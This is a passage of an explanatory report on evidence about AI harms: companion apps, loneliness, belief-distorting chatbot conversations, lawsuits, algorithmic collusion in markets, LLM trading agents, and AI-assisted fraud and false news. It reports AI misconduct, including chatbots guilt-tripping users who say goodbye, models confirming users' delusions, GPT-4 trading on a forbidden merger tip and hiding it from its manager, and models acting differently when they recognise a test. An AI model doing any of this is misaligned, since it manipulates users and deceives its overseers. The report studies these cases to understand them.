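AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer difficult questions, for example about films. People without AI declined 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. People who could consult an AI were much less likely to decline, even though they still had that option.

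The analysts' agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. To remedy this, an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or make the best case for each side. Either would take only slightly longer, but it is untested whether busy people would read both cases.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and an app that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to make leaving difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested whether companion apps do this. They had GPT play a person chatting with each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app.

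More than a third of the replies to users' goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. In follow-up experiments with American adults, manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as neutral replies did. Curiosity and anger seemed to keep them there more than enjoyment did. People who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses these tactics may lose customers in the long run.

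The apps' behaviour doesn't show whether anyone intended the tactics. A developer might have written them in, training on engagement might have produced them, or the models might have imitated clingy characters in fiction. One of the six apps, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of the tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

### Relief from loneliness, and dependence

AI companions also help people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. A six-week study found that a wellbeing companion app improved students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with that of students who did not have the app.

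In another experiment in the review, however, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The people in that group had met briefly first, which may explain part of the difference. But a chatbot is usually easier to reach in the middle of the night than a willing stranger.

The largest randomised study of longer use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free).

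On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, these changes may have had another cause, such as the season. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. This held after the researchers accounted for how people had felt at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, and someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

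The assigned features had small and mixed effects. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people assigned free conversation. Among people with equal use, those with voice chatbots were less lonely and less dependent than those with text chatbots, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. The advantage is also hard to interpret, because voice led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment.

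Most participants had never used a companion app, and they averaged about five minutes a day. The study therefore reveals little about people who spend hours with a chatbot they regard as a partner. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people, though this doesn't prove cause either.

Some teenagers already turn to AI for this kind of support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 12% of whom had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Cheng and colleagues cite another survey, in which 30% of teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of a person. Neither figure measures whether the conversations left teenagers more or less lonely.

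### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can't measure how often serious problems occur in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or replace their own moral judgement or personal decisions.

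The table converts some of the rates into numbers for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
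| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |

Serious problems were therefore rare, but at this scale they would affect many people. They were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

The model misled people more often by validating what they already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. In the worst cases, users said they were being watched or persecuted, the model answered with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with more elaborate versions. Other users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the model had written, and a recurring comment was "it wasn't me".

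These figures are approximate. A model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The model also rated each conversation separately. The count would miss a person who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it, so the researchers consider the rates of actual harm a probable minimum. On the other hand, someone who seemed deluded might have been right or writing fiction.

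In a separate analysis of more than 500,000 rated conversations, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise might reflect changes in the models, in who left ratings, or in how willing people were to confide.

Those ratings also matter for training. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm. People who showed signs of having adopted a false belief were also unusually approving, while those who had acted on the model's advice against their own values were much less so. Someone who regrets sending a message has a reason to complain, but someone who still holds a false belief does not, so ratings are least useful for detecting harm that users can't see.

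A standard preference model gave a weaker signal than users' raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and let the preference model choose among them. Choosing from more replies didn't make the problem much better or worse. This suggests that modern training may not encourage such behaviour as strongly as training on users' ratings would, but it doesn't reliably discourage it either.

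### Delusions, self-harm and the courts

The most serious claims about chatbots concern delusions and suicide, and three kinds of evidence for them are easy to confuse. Case reports describe people whose delusions developed or worsened during long conversations with a chatbot. These reports establish that the two can occur together, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since a person who is becoming ill may seek out something that is always available and doesn't object. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues found make it plausible that a model's agreement can deepen a delusion, whatever started it.

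Court complaints contain detailed transcripts, but plaintiffs choose which parts to present, and their allegations are not court findings. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him to harm himself. In its reply, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can respond well most of the time and still fail at a critical moment. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

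Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

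Causal evidence is the scarcest kind. Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that might make them worse, so the randomised studies cover milder outcomes, such as certainty about a quarrel or a small change in loneliness. They don't show that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, but they are too small to rule out an effect on a small number of people. Evidence of benefits is scarce too, because a person whom a chatbot talked out of self-harm doesn't appear in any complaint. The states' cases may depend less on causation than the private ones do, since much of the states' argument concerns what OpenAI told parents about the product and what it knew at the time.

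## Can AI traders collude or manipulate prices?

Trading algorithms affect the prices at which everyone buys and sells, so they can harm people who have never heard of them, whereas a misleading chatbot harms the people who talk to it. If the risky fund in the savings app holds shares, for example, its customers need the stock market to be liquid, so that the fund can buy or sell a lot of shares quickly without moving the price much. They also need prices to be informative, which means that prices reflect what traders know about a company's worth.

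Collusion occurs when competitors hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. People usually need to communicate to manage this, but in tacit collusion, competitors keep profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. In price manipulation, a trader pushes a price away from what the asset is worth and profits from people who trade at the distorted price. A person can do this by spreading false news, but an algorithm may be able to do it through its trades alone.

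### How a trading algorithm learns

Most of the evidence on collusion between trading algorithms comes from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each trade, the algorithm updates one cell:

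new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (reward + d × best next value)

The learning rate, a, sets how much weight the latest trade gets. The discount factor, d, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The best next value is the highest number in the row for the situation the trade led to.

Suppose the cell for buying 100 shares after a price rise holds 10. The algorithm buys, earns 2, and reaches a situation where the best value is 12. If a is 0.1 and d is 0.9, the estimate from the latest trade is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. The cell's new value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12.8 = 10.28.

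At first, the algorithm mostly picks actions at random to explore. Over time it explores less and increasingly picks the action with the highest value. It updates only the value of the action it just took, so it stops learning about actions it no longer takes.

### Why traders gain by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, put such algorithms into a simulated market. A new asset goes on sale in each period, and four kinds of participant trade it:

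- Speculators, usually two of them, know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period.
- Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- Some investors ignore news and buy more when the price looks low.
- A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them.

Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than people expect. If the two speculators compete, the model predicts that their orders will raise the price by about 67 cents on average, which leaves them a profit of 33 cents a share. If each orders a quarter less, the price rises by only 50 cents and they earn 50 cents a share. Their total profit is an eighth higher, but the price reflects less of the good news. Each speculator could earn still more by ordering more while the other held back, so something has to keep them both from doing that.

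Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms that could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. They ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. On average, the algorithms' profits were between the competitive level and that of a perfect cartel, in which the speculators act as one. Profits were highest when there was very little noise trading or a great deal of it. In a market with little noise, the algorithms' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, and about 10% higher than competing speculators would earn.

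### Punishment in a quiet market

When there is little noise, the threat of lower future profits keeps the algorithms from trading harder. Suppose two traders each earn 10 per period when both hold back. If one trades hard, it earns 14 for one period, but from then on both trade hard and earn 6 each per period.

Deviating gains the trader 4 now and costs it 4 in every later period. With a discount factor of d, those later losses are worth 4d/(1 − d) today. That is at least 4 when d is at least 0.5, so holding back is then at least as good as deviating. If d is 0.4, the later losses are worth about 2.7, and the trader does better by deviating. If d is 0.9, they are worth 36, and it does better by holding back.

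Punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the traders went back to earning 10 after two periods of punishment, holding back would still be more profitable for any d above about 0.62. Dou and colleagues set d to 0.95 in most of their simulations.

Traders in this market can see the price but not each other's orders. When there is little noise, an unusually large price movement suggests that someone has traded too aggressively. To test whether the algorithms had learned to respond to this, the researchers added unexpected orders after training. An order about 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order had no effect on what the algorithms did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the algorithms trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and somewhat more aggressively in the period after that. The algorithms seem to respond about equally to any order above a certain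 size.

The best evidence that these responses sustain the high profits is that the extra profits disappeared in another test, when the researchers stopped the algorithms from using the previous price.

The algorithms can learn this behavior without understanding punishment. While they trade aggressively against each other, profits are poor, and their estimates of what aggressive trading will earn fall. Eventually, they hold back after a moderate price movement and earn more. Holding back leads to another moderate price movement, so the pattern repeats. Aggressive trading remains the best choice only after a large price movement, where it works as a punishment.

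### Bad luck in a noisy market

With a lot of noise trading, the previous price reveals little about what the other speculator did, so punishment can't work. A flaw in how the algorithms learn makes them hold back anyway.

Suppose an algorithm values hard trading at 10 and cautious trading at 9, with the other numbers unchanged from the earlier example. It trades hard, but noise traders happen to buy at the same time and push up the price it pays. It loses 30, and the value of hard trading falls to 7.08. Cautious trading now has the higher value, so the algorithm switches to it. If it has almost stopped exploring, it may never correct for the unlucky loss.

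If the algorithm had gained 34 instead, its estimate of hard trading's value would have risen to 13.48. It would have kept trading hard, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. This bias affects hard trading most because its wins and losses are bigger.

Dou and colleagues call the learning flaw "artificial stupidity" and the punishment pattern "artificial intelligence". The table compares the two in markets where investors who ignore news are common.

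| | Little noise | A lot of noise |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the algorithms cautious | Hard trading by both after a large price movement | Estimates that make hard trading look worse than it is |
| What the rival does after one algorithm deviates | Trades harder | Nothing |
| Effect of adding some noise | Less restraint | More restraint |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | More restraint | Almost none |
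| Effect of more speculators | Less restraint, from about four upwards | Less restraint |

These differences complicate regulation. Limiting an algorithm's memory could prevent punishment but make the learning flaw worse, as the researchers point out.

### Is it collusion?

The financial commentator Aaron Brown thinks "collusion" is the wrong word. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how there can be "secret agreements without agreements". Dou and colleagues instead define traders as colluding if they earn more than they would under competition and pass up short-term gains that would come at each other's expense. This definition doesn't require intent, although collusion under competition law usually involves communication or a shared plan.

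It may matter more in practice whether anyone punishes a trader who deviates. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this by copying a running market, forcing one trader to deviate in the copy, and comparing the two. In their main trading market, Q-learning algorithms moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel's. But the rival never reacted to a deviation, and deviating was profitable. When the researchers let the algorithms also update their estimates for actions they had not taken, the bias toward cartel-like trading disappeared.

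A firm whose algorithm has this bias loses money by trading too cautiously, so it has a reason to fix the problem. It has no such reason if its algorithm holds back because rivals would punish it. Collusion sustained by punishment is therefore probably harder to eliminate, but it is less certain that it occurs in financial markets. When Tran and Yu reduced the noise, the rival responded to deviations, but too weakly to make them unprofitable. By contrast, Q-learning algorithms clearly punished deviations in a simulated market where firms set prices for goods.

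### Pumping up a price

The algorithms in the first paper react to the last price. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a follow-up with Goldstein and Ji in which the algorithms also plan, taking account of how today's trades will change later prices. The market in the follow-up includes trend followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

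Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from $100 to $105. The scheme would then work like this:

1. The algorithms all buy heavily and push the price to $108.
2. Trend followers notice the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $115.
3. The algorithms sell to the trend followers at these high prices.
4. The price falls back to $105, and the trend followers lose money.

The same scheme can work in reverse after bad news. The scheme is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each algorithm could gain by selling before the others do. If the price never gets that high, the others can do little to punish an algorithm that didn't play its part. When trend following was strong, the simulated algorithms still learned to coordinate on these schemes without communicating, by using a more complicated set of price triggers.

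In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein suggests that regulators may worry more about this behaviour than about collusion, because it makes prices unstable as well as less informative. But the scheme needs people to keep chasing rising prices. Real trend followers who kept losing money might change their strategy or give up, and other traders might bet against the bubble earlier than the model allows.

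### Market makers that stop competing too soon

Market makers, like speculators, could be algorithms. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) summarises a study by Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo, who simulated market makers that learn by trial and error. Each one quotes a price, and the investor buys from the cheapest. In theory, the market makers should keep undercutting each other until none makes a profit.

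The simulated market makers undercut each other at first, but then stopped. Even after about a million simulated trades, some of their prices were almost twice the break-even level. They might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly, and real markets change too quickly for that. They also raised prices quickly when conditions worsened and lowered them slowly when conditions improved.

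Dou and colleagues describe these market makers as "stateless", meaning they don't consider past prices. They therefore can't punish each other, so their high prices must come from how they learn. The two studies found similar results for different market roles, which makes the learning flaw more credible. But both used simple trial-and-error learners, so they could share limitations.

US regulators have reduced the smallest allowed price step for some shares from a cent to half a cent to encourage competition. In the study's simulations, smaller steps sometimes raised investors' costs, because the algorithms had more prices to test and learned less about each one. Adding market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level.

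### Do simulations predict real markets?

People in laboratory experiments may behave differently than they would in the real world. Goldstein argues that this worry is "unlikely to arise" with AI agents, because they don't know the difference between the two settings. In the slides for the talk, Goldstein (2026) uses the milder phrase "less subject to external validity concerns".

This is correct for Q-learning in the narrow sense that an algorithm consisting of a table of numbers will do the same thing in any market that gives it the same inputs. But a real market may give it quite different inputs from the simple simulated one, where speculators know exactly what the asset is worth, a new asset replaces the old one each period, and the basic conditions never change.

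The algorithms also needed about 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle down. At one period per second during US stock market hours, this would take between three and 8,000 years. Faster trading would shorten this, but the market would still have to stay much the same throughout.

A firm can avoid the wait by training its algorithm in its own simulator. Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often do this. The algorithm would then learn from simulated rivals, and it is unclear whether two firms' algorithms would still hold back when they first traded against each other in a real market.

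Nobody has the data to check whether AI traders collude in real markets. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. The first paper describes its simulations as a proof of concept. They show only the possible harm, and better algorithms might also have the benefit of spreading information into prices faster. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that "broader investigation is needed" to judge whether AI helps or hurts overall.

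The evidence for algorithmic collusion is better in retail than on stock exchanges. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of local markets in Germany with two competing petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This is evidence that algorithmic collusion can happen outside simulations. However, petrol stations can see their rivals' prices, while traders on an exchange usually can't tell who placed an order.

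Goldstein's argument is much weaker for language models. They can sometimes recognise a test from its description, and a prompt about two firms setting prices in repeated rounds looks a lot like an economics exercise. They may also behave differently in simulations for other reasons, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it used more manipulative cues with simulated people than with real ones. Their simulated results therefore need checking in realistic settings, just as results from human experiments do.

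### Language models as traders and sellers

In an early experiment in 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a language model would break the rules when trading alone. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it a merger tip that it was not allowed to use. GPT-4 often traded on the tip anyway and then hid the real reason from its manager. This showed that a model could commit and conceal a kind of market abuse without being told to, but GPT-4 is now very old, and the scenario strongly invited the behaviour.

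In most newer experiments, several models compete with each other, usually to sell goods. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. In simulated auctions, sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. They also colluded more when an authority figure pressured them, and less under regulatory oversight.

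How a company sets up the model also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical products. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, so economic theory predicts that prices will fall close to cost. Models that set a price in every round, after seeing a full record of their own and their rival's prices, kept prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the model instead saw a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature mattered most. But the results do mean that a regulator can't judge a pricing agent by its underlying model alone.

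Collusion also depends on which agents compete. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that identical patient agents (those that valued future profits) kept prices high, while pairing agents that differed in patience weakened the effect. Pairs of patient agents running a recent closed-source model raised prices by 57%, compared with 22% for pairs running DeepSeek-R1. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did little to lower prices, because the large one could set a high price and the small one could follow it.

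These experiments mainly measure prices, and prices can make agents look collusive when they aren't. Tran and Yu used their test for punishment on 13 language models with no special training for the task. Some models placed orders of roughly the same size however much noise trading there was. This looked like fierce competition when there was little noise trading and like an extreme cartel when there was a lot. GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level in both cases.

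None of the language models punished a rival in the trading market unless the researchers told it to. In the pricing market, only one of the nine models, GPT-5.2, punished a rival. It fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. This is fairly reassuring about untrained language models, although the researchers didn't test the leading models of other companies.

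Training could change this. Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, and learned to keep prices high. Others trained against a rival that often undercut them, and learned to match its cuts. Against copies of themselves, both kinds could charge about the same high price and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so a regulator who looked only at prices and profits could not tell them apart. But only the models that had learned to match cuts could make undercutting unprofitable, which they did in four of nine training runs.

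Reading what the models write would not solve the problem either. Several models in the pricing market wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. The survey also describes a study in which the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

### Thousands of agents with real money

Language models already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two trading systems built by the researchers' own company, DX Research Group. In one, copies of the language model Qwen3-235B traded on 3,505 accounts that people had funded, for 21 days in February and March 2026. The models could choose among 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually have no business behind them.

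On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within one hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The accounts' holdings became more alike over time. Only 16% of accounts finished with a profit.

This was herding rather than collusion. Colluding traders hold back so that they all earn more, whereas these agents rushed into the same trade and mostly lost money. Herding can still harm other people by pushing a price too high and then too low. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may share the same errors, and all of these agents ran the same model. But people who buy memecoins also tend to crowd into the same coin, and the report doesn't compare the agents with human traders in the same market.

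Such herding might start with the lists that agents are shown. In the company's other system, which mostly traded with pretend money, agents saw short lists of assets, including the three whose prices had risen most. They picked the asset in third place about 1.75 times as often as the one in fourth place, which was not on the list, although the two were otherwise similar. A manipulator might therefore be able to attract many agents by raising an asset's price just enough to get it listed. This would require no collusion between the agents and no false information, but Barton and colleagues did not test it.

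## How is AI used in investment fraud and false market news?

Although a trading algorithm can distort a price without anyone telling a lie, many other financial harms depend on one, and AI can help people produce it as text, speech or images. A fraudster may deceive one person into sending money, and that person can lose all of it. A false story may also mislead many traders at once and move a price. This usually costs each trader a small percentage, but it can affect anyone who trades before the correction.

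### AI in the official fraud figures

Chatbots have steered people towards worse funds in experiments, but it is harder to establish how much money criminals take with AI's help. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted the complaints that mentioned AI, and found 22,364, about 2% of all complaints.

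| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fraud using business email | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating the government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

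These shares could be too high if some victims mentioned AI only because a fake investment site claimed to trade with it. They could also be too low, since someone who spent weeks exchanging messages with a model may never have suspected it. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would exist even if the remaining frauds involved no AI.

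The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded losses of $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds. It does not estimate AI's share. Adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies.

Most victims never report their losses. People reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimated the losses at $196 billion after adjusting for underreporting, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. Unreported losses may therefore be far larger than all the losses the FBI has linked to AI.

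### The video call at Arup

One of the best-documented deepfake frauds hit the British engineering firm Arup in January 2024. A deepfake is AI-generated video or audio that imitates a real person. An employee in Arup's Hong Kong office joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, according to a police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million).

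Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company. The fake video call probably helped the fraud succeed, because someone who doubts an email may still trust several familiar faces. But calling the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

The South China Morning Post reported that Hong Kong police had never encountered a bogus video conference like this. Frauds against individuals tend to involve smaller sums. In 2025, people reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams in complaints to the FBI. In these scams, callers can use a cloned voice to sound like a relative in trouble.

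### How well AI-written messages work

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, by Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), is one of the largest controlled comparisons of AI-written and human-written scam messages. Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other information. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from the same prompts. A university sent one of the six emails to each of its 9,129 employees as part of its regular security exercises.

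| Subject of the email | Clicked (human-written) | Clicked (AI-written) | Entered information (human-written) | Entered information (AI-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4's email got clearly more clicks and more information only when the subject was the eclipse. Each writer produced just one email on that subject, so GPT-4 may have written one good message. The pretext mattered much more than the writer. People were over four times as likely to click on a request from a supervisor as on a job offer. Newer models may write better emails, but this may add little if people click mainly because the pretext is plausible.

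AI may help fraudsters mainly by saving labour. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that researched each target and wrote the phishing email. The study randomly assigned 101 people to four groups. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email.

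These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday life, because the participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. Each group also had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed the group's rate by about 4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when fraudsters target large numbers of people.

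### A week of friendly conversation

In "romance-baiting", a form of investment fraud, the fraudster spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance, then introduces a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether AI could build the friendship in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a trained member of university staff, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

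On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more, and some praised it as a good listener.

This is good evidence that a model could keep up a false identity for a week, but weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings. The two partners recommended different apps, and installing an app is a small risk. Participants had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The human partners had six hours of training, so they were probably less skilled than career fraudsters.

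Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve the writing and draft replies.

No interviewee described a fully automated scam. Trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model, and managers left the final stage, when the victim hands over money, to their most experienced staff. In one operation of about 300 people, however, 87% of the staff worked on the earlier conversations, which are the easiest part to automate. The interviews ended in 2025, and cheaper models may have changed the cost comparison with workers since then. Automation could increase the number of victims while reducing the demand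 for forced labour.

### False news that moves a price

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.3%. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) describes this as possibly the first time an AI-generated image moved the market. The dip lasted ten minutes, according to AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). Someone with $1,000 in an index fund would have lost about $3, and only if they sold during the dip.

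It isn't certain that the image caused the fall, or even that AI produced the image. Snopes writes only that it "may have" caused the dip, and small movements in share prices are common. The local fire department denied the story just before 10:30, according to PolitiFact fact-checker Kertscher. If the dip began just after 10:00 and lasted ten minutes, prices recovered before that denial. Some traders had probably rejected the story by then, perhaps because the building in the picture was not the Pentagon.

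False news made without AI can move prices much further. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a trusted news source, and posted one short message falsely reporting explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 briefly fell by almost 1%, about three times as much as in 2023.

A better-documented case occurred on 7 April 2025, when social media accounts falsely reported that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The story seems to have come from a misunderstood television interview. US shares rose by several percent within minutes, then fell back after the White House denied the report. The claim probably had more effect than a convincing picture would have had, because it was plausible and mattered to almost every large company.

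### When a correction comes too late

Many people in large markets have a reason to check a story, so false ones are corrected quickly and do less damage. A trader who knows that the Pentagon is intact can buy shares while they are cheap and profit when the price recovers, and those purchases help push the price back up. Small, brief movements also leave little profit for whoever spread the story. A $10 million bet on a 0.3% fall would earn about $30,000 before costs.

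Thinly traded assets, which few people buy or sell each day, have much less protection. Suppose a tiny company's shares usually cost $1, and a fake video appears to show its chief executive announcing a takeover. Even modest purchases might push the price to $1.40. If no journalist follows the company, its denial may not reach investors until the next morning. Someone who bought at $1.40 would lose 29% when the price returned to $1, and whoever sold to them would keep the gain.

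The organisers of fake investment clubs can both deceive individuals and manipulate prices in this way, by persuading members to buy a small company's shares and then selling their own. The FBI received about 1,600 complaints about investment club scams in 2025, with losses of about $160 million. It reports that such clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives, but it doesn't estimate how many of the complaints involved these videos or voices.

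Corrections can also fail to undo the harm from false news in larger markets. Some investors leave instructions to sell automatically if a price falls below a certain level, and a recovery ten minutes later doesn't reverse those sales. A false rumour that a bank is failing can come true if enough customers rush to withdraw their money.

### How much of the Binance theft was due to AI?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance after spending months getting into its systems. Binance said the attack involved fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The company said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*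 (2026).

Identifying the thieves does not show how much AI contributed to the theft. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools, and that the other steps needed no AI.

The two situations Segal distinguishes call for different remedies. If the hackers used a commercial model to plan the theft or conduct the interviews, its developer might have been able to detect them or refuse to help. If they took over a tool that already had access to Binance's systems, the obvious remedy is for Binance to restrict what the tool can do. To measure AI's contribution, investigators would need to know whether the hackers could have stolen the money without the tool, and how much longer it would have taken. The account also comes from Binance, which has a reason to emphasise how sophisticated the attack was because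 its own security failed.

The FBI's AI label requires only that a complaint mention AI, so a complaint about this theft that described the hijacked tool would qualify. The theft was worth about seven times all the losses that carried the label in 2025. Counting it would make AI-related crime appear to have risen sharply, even if AI played a minor part in the theft.

### Using AI to catch fraud

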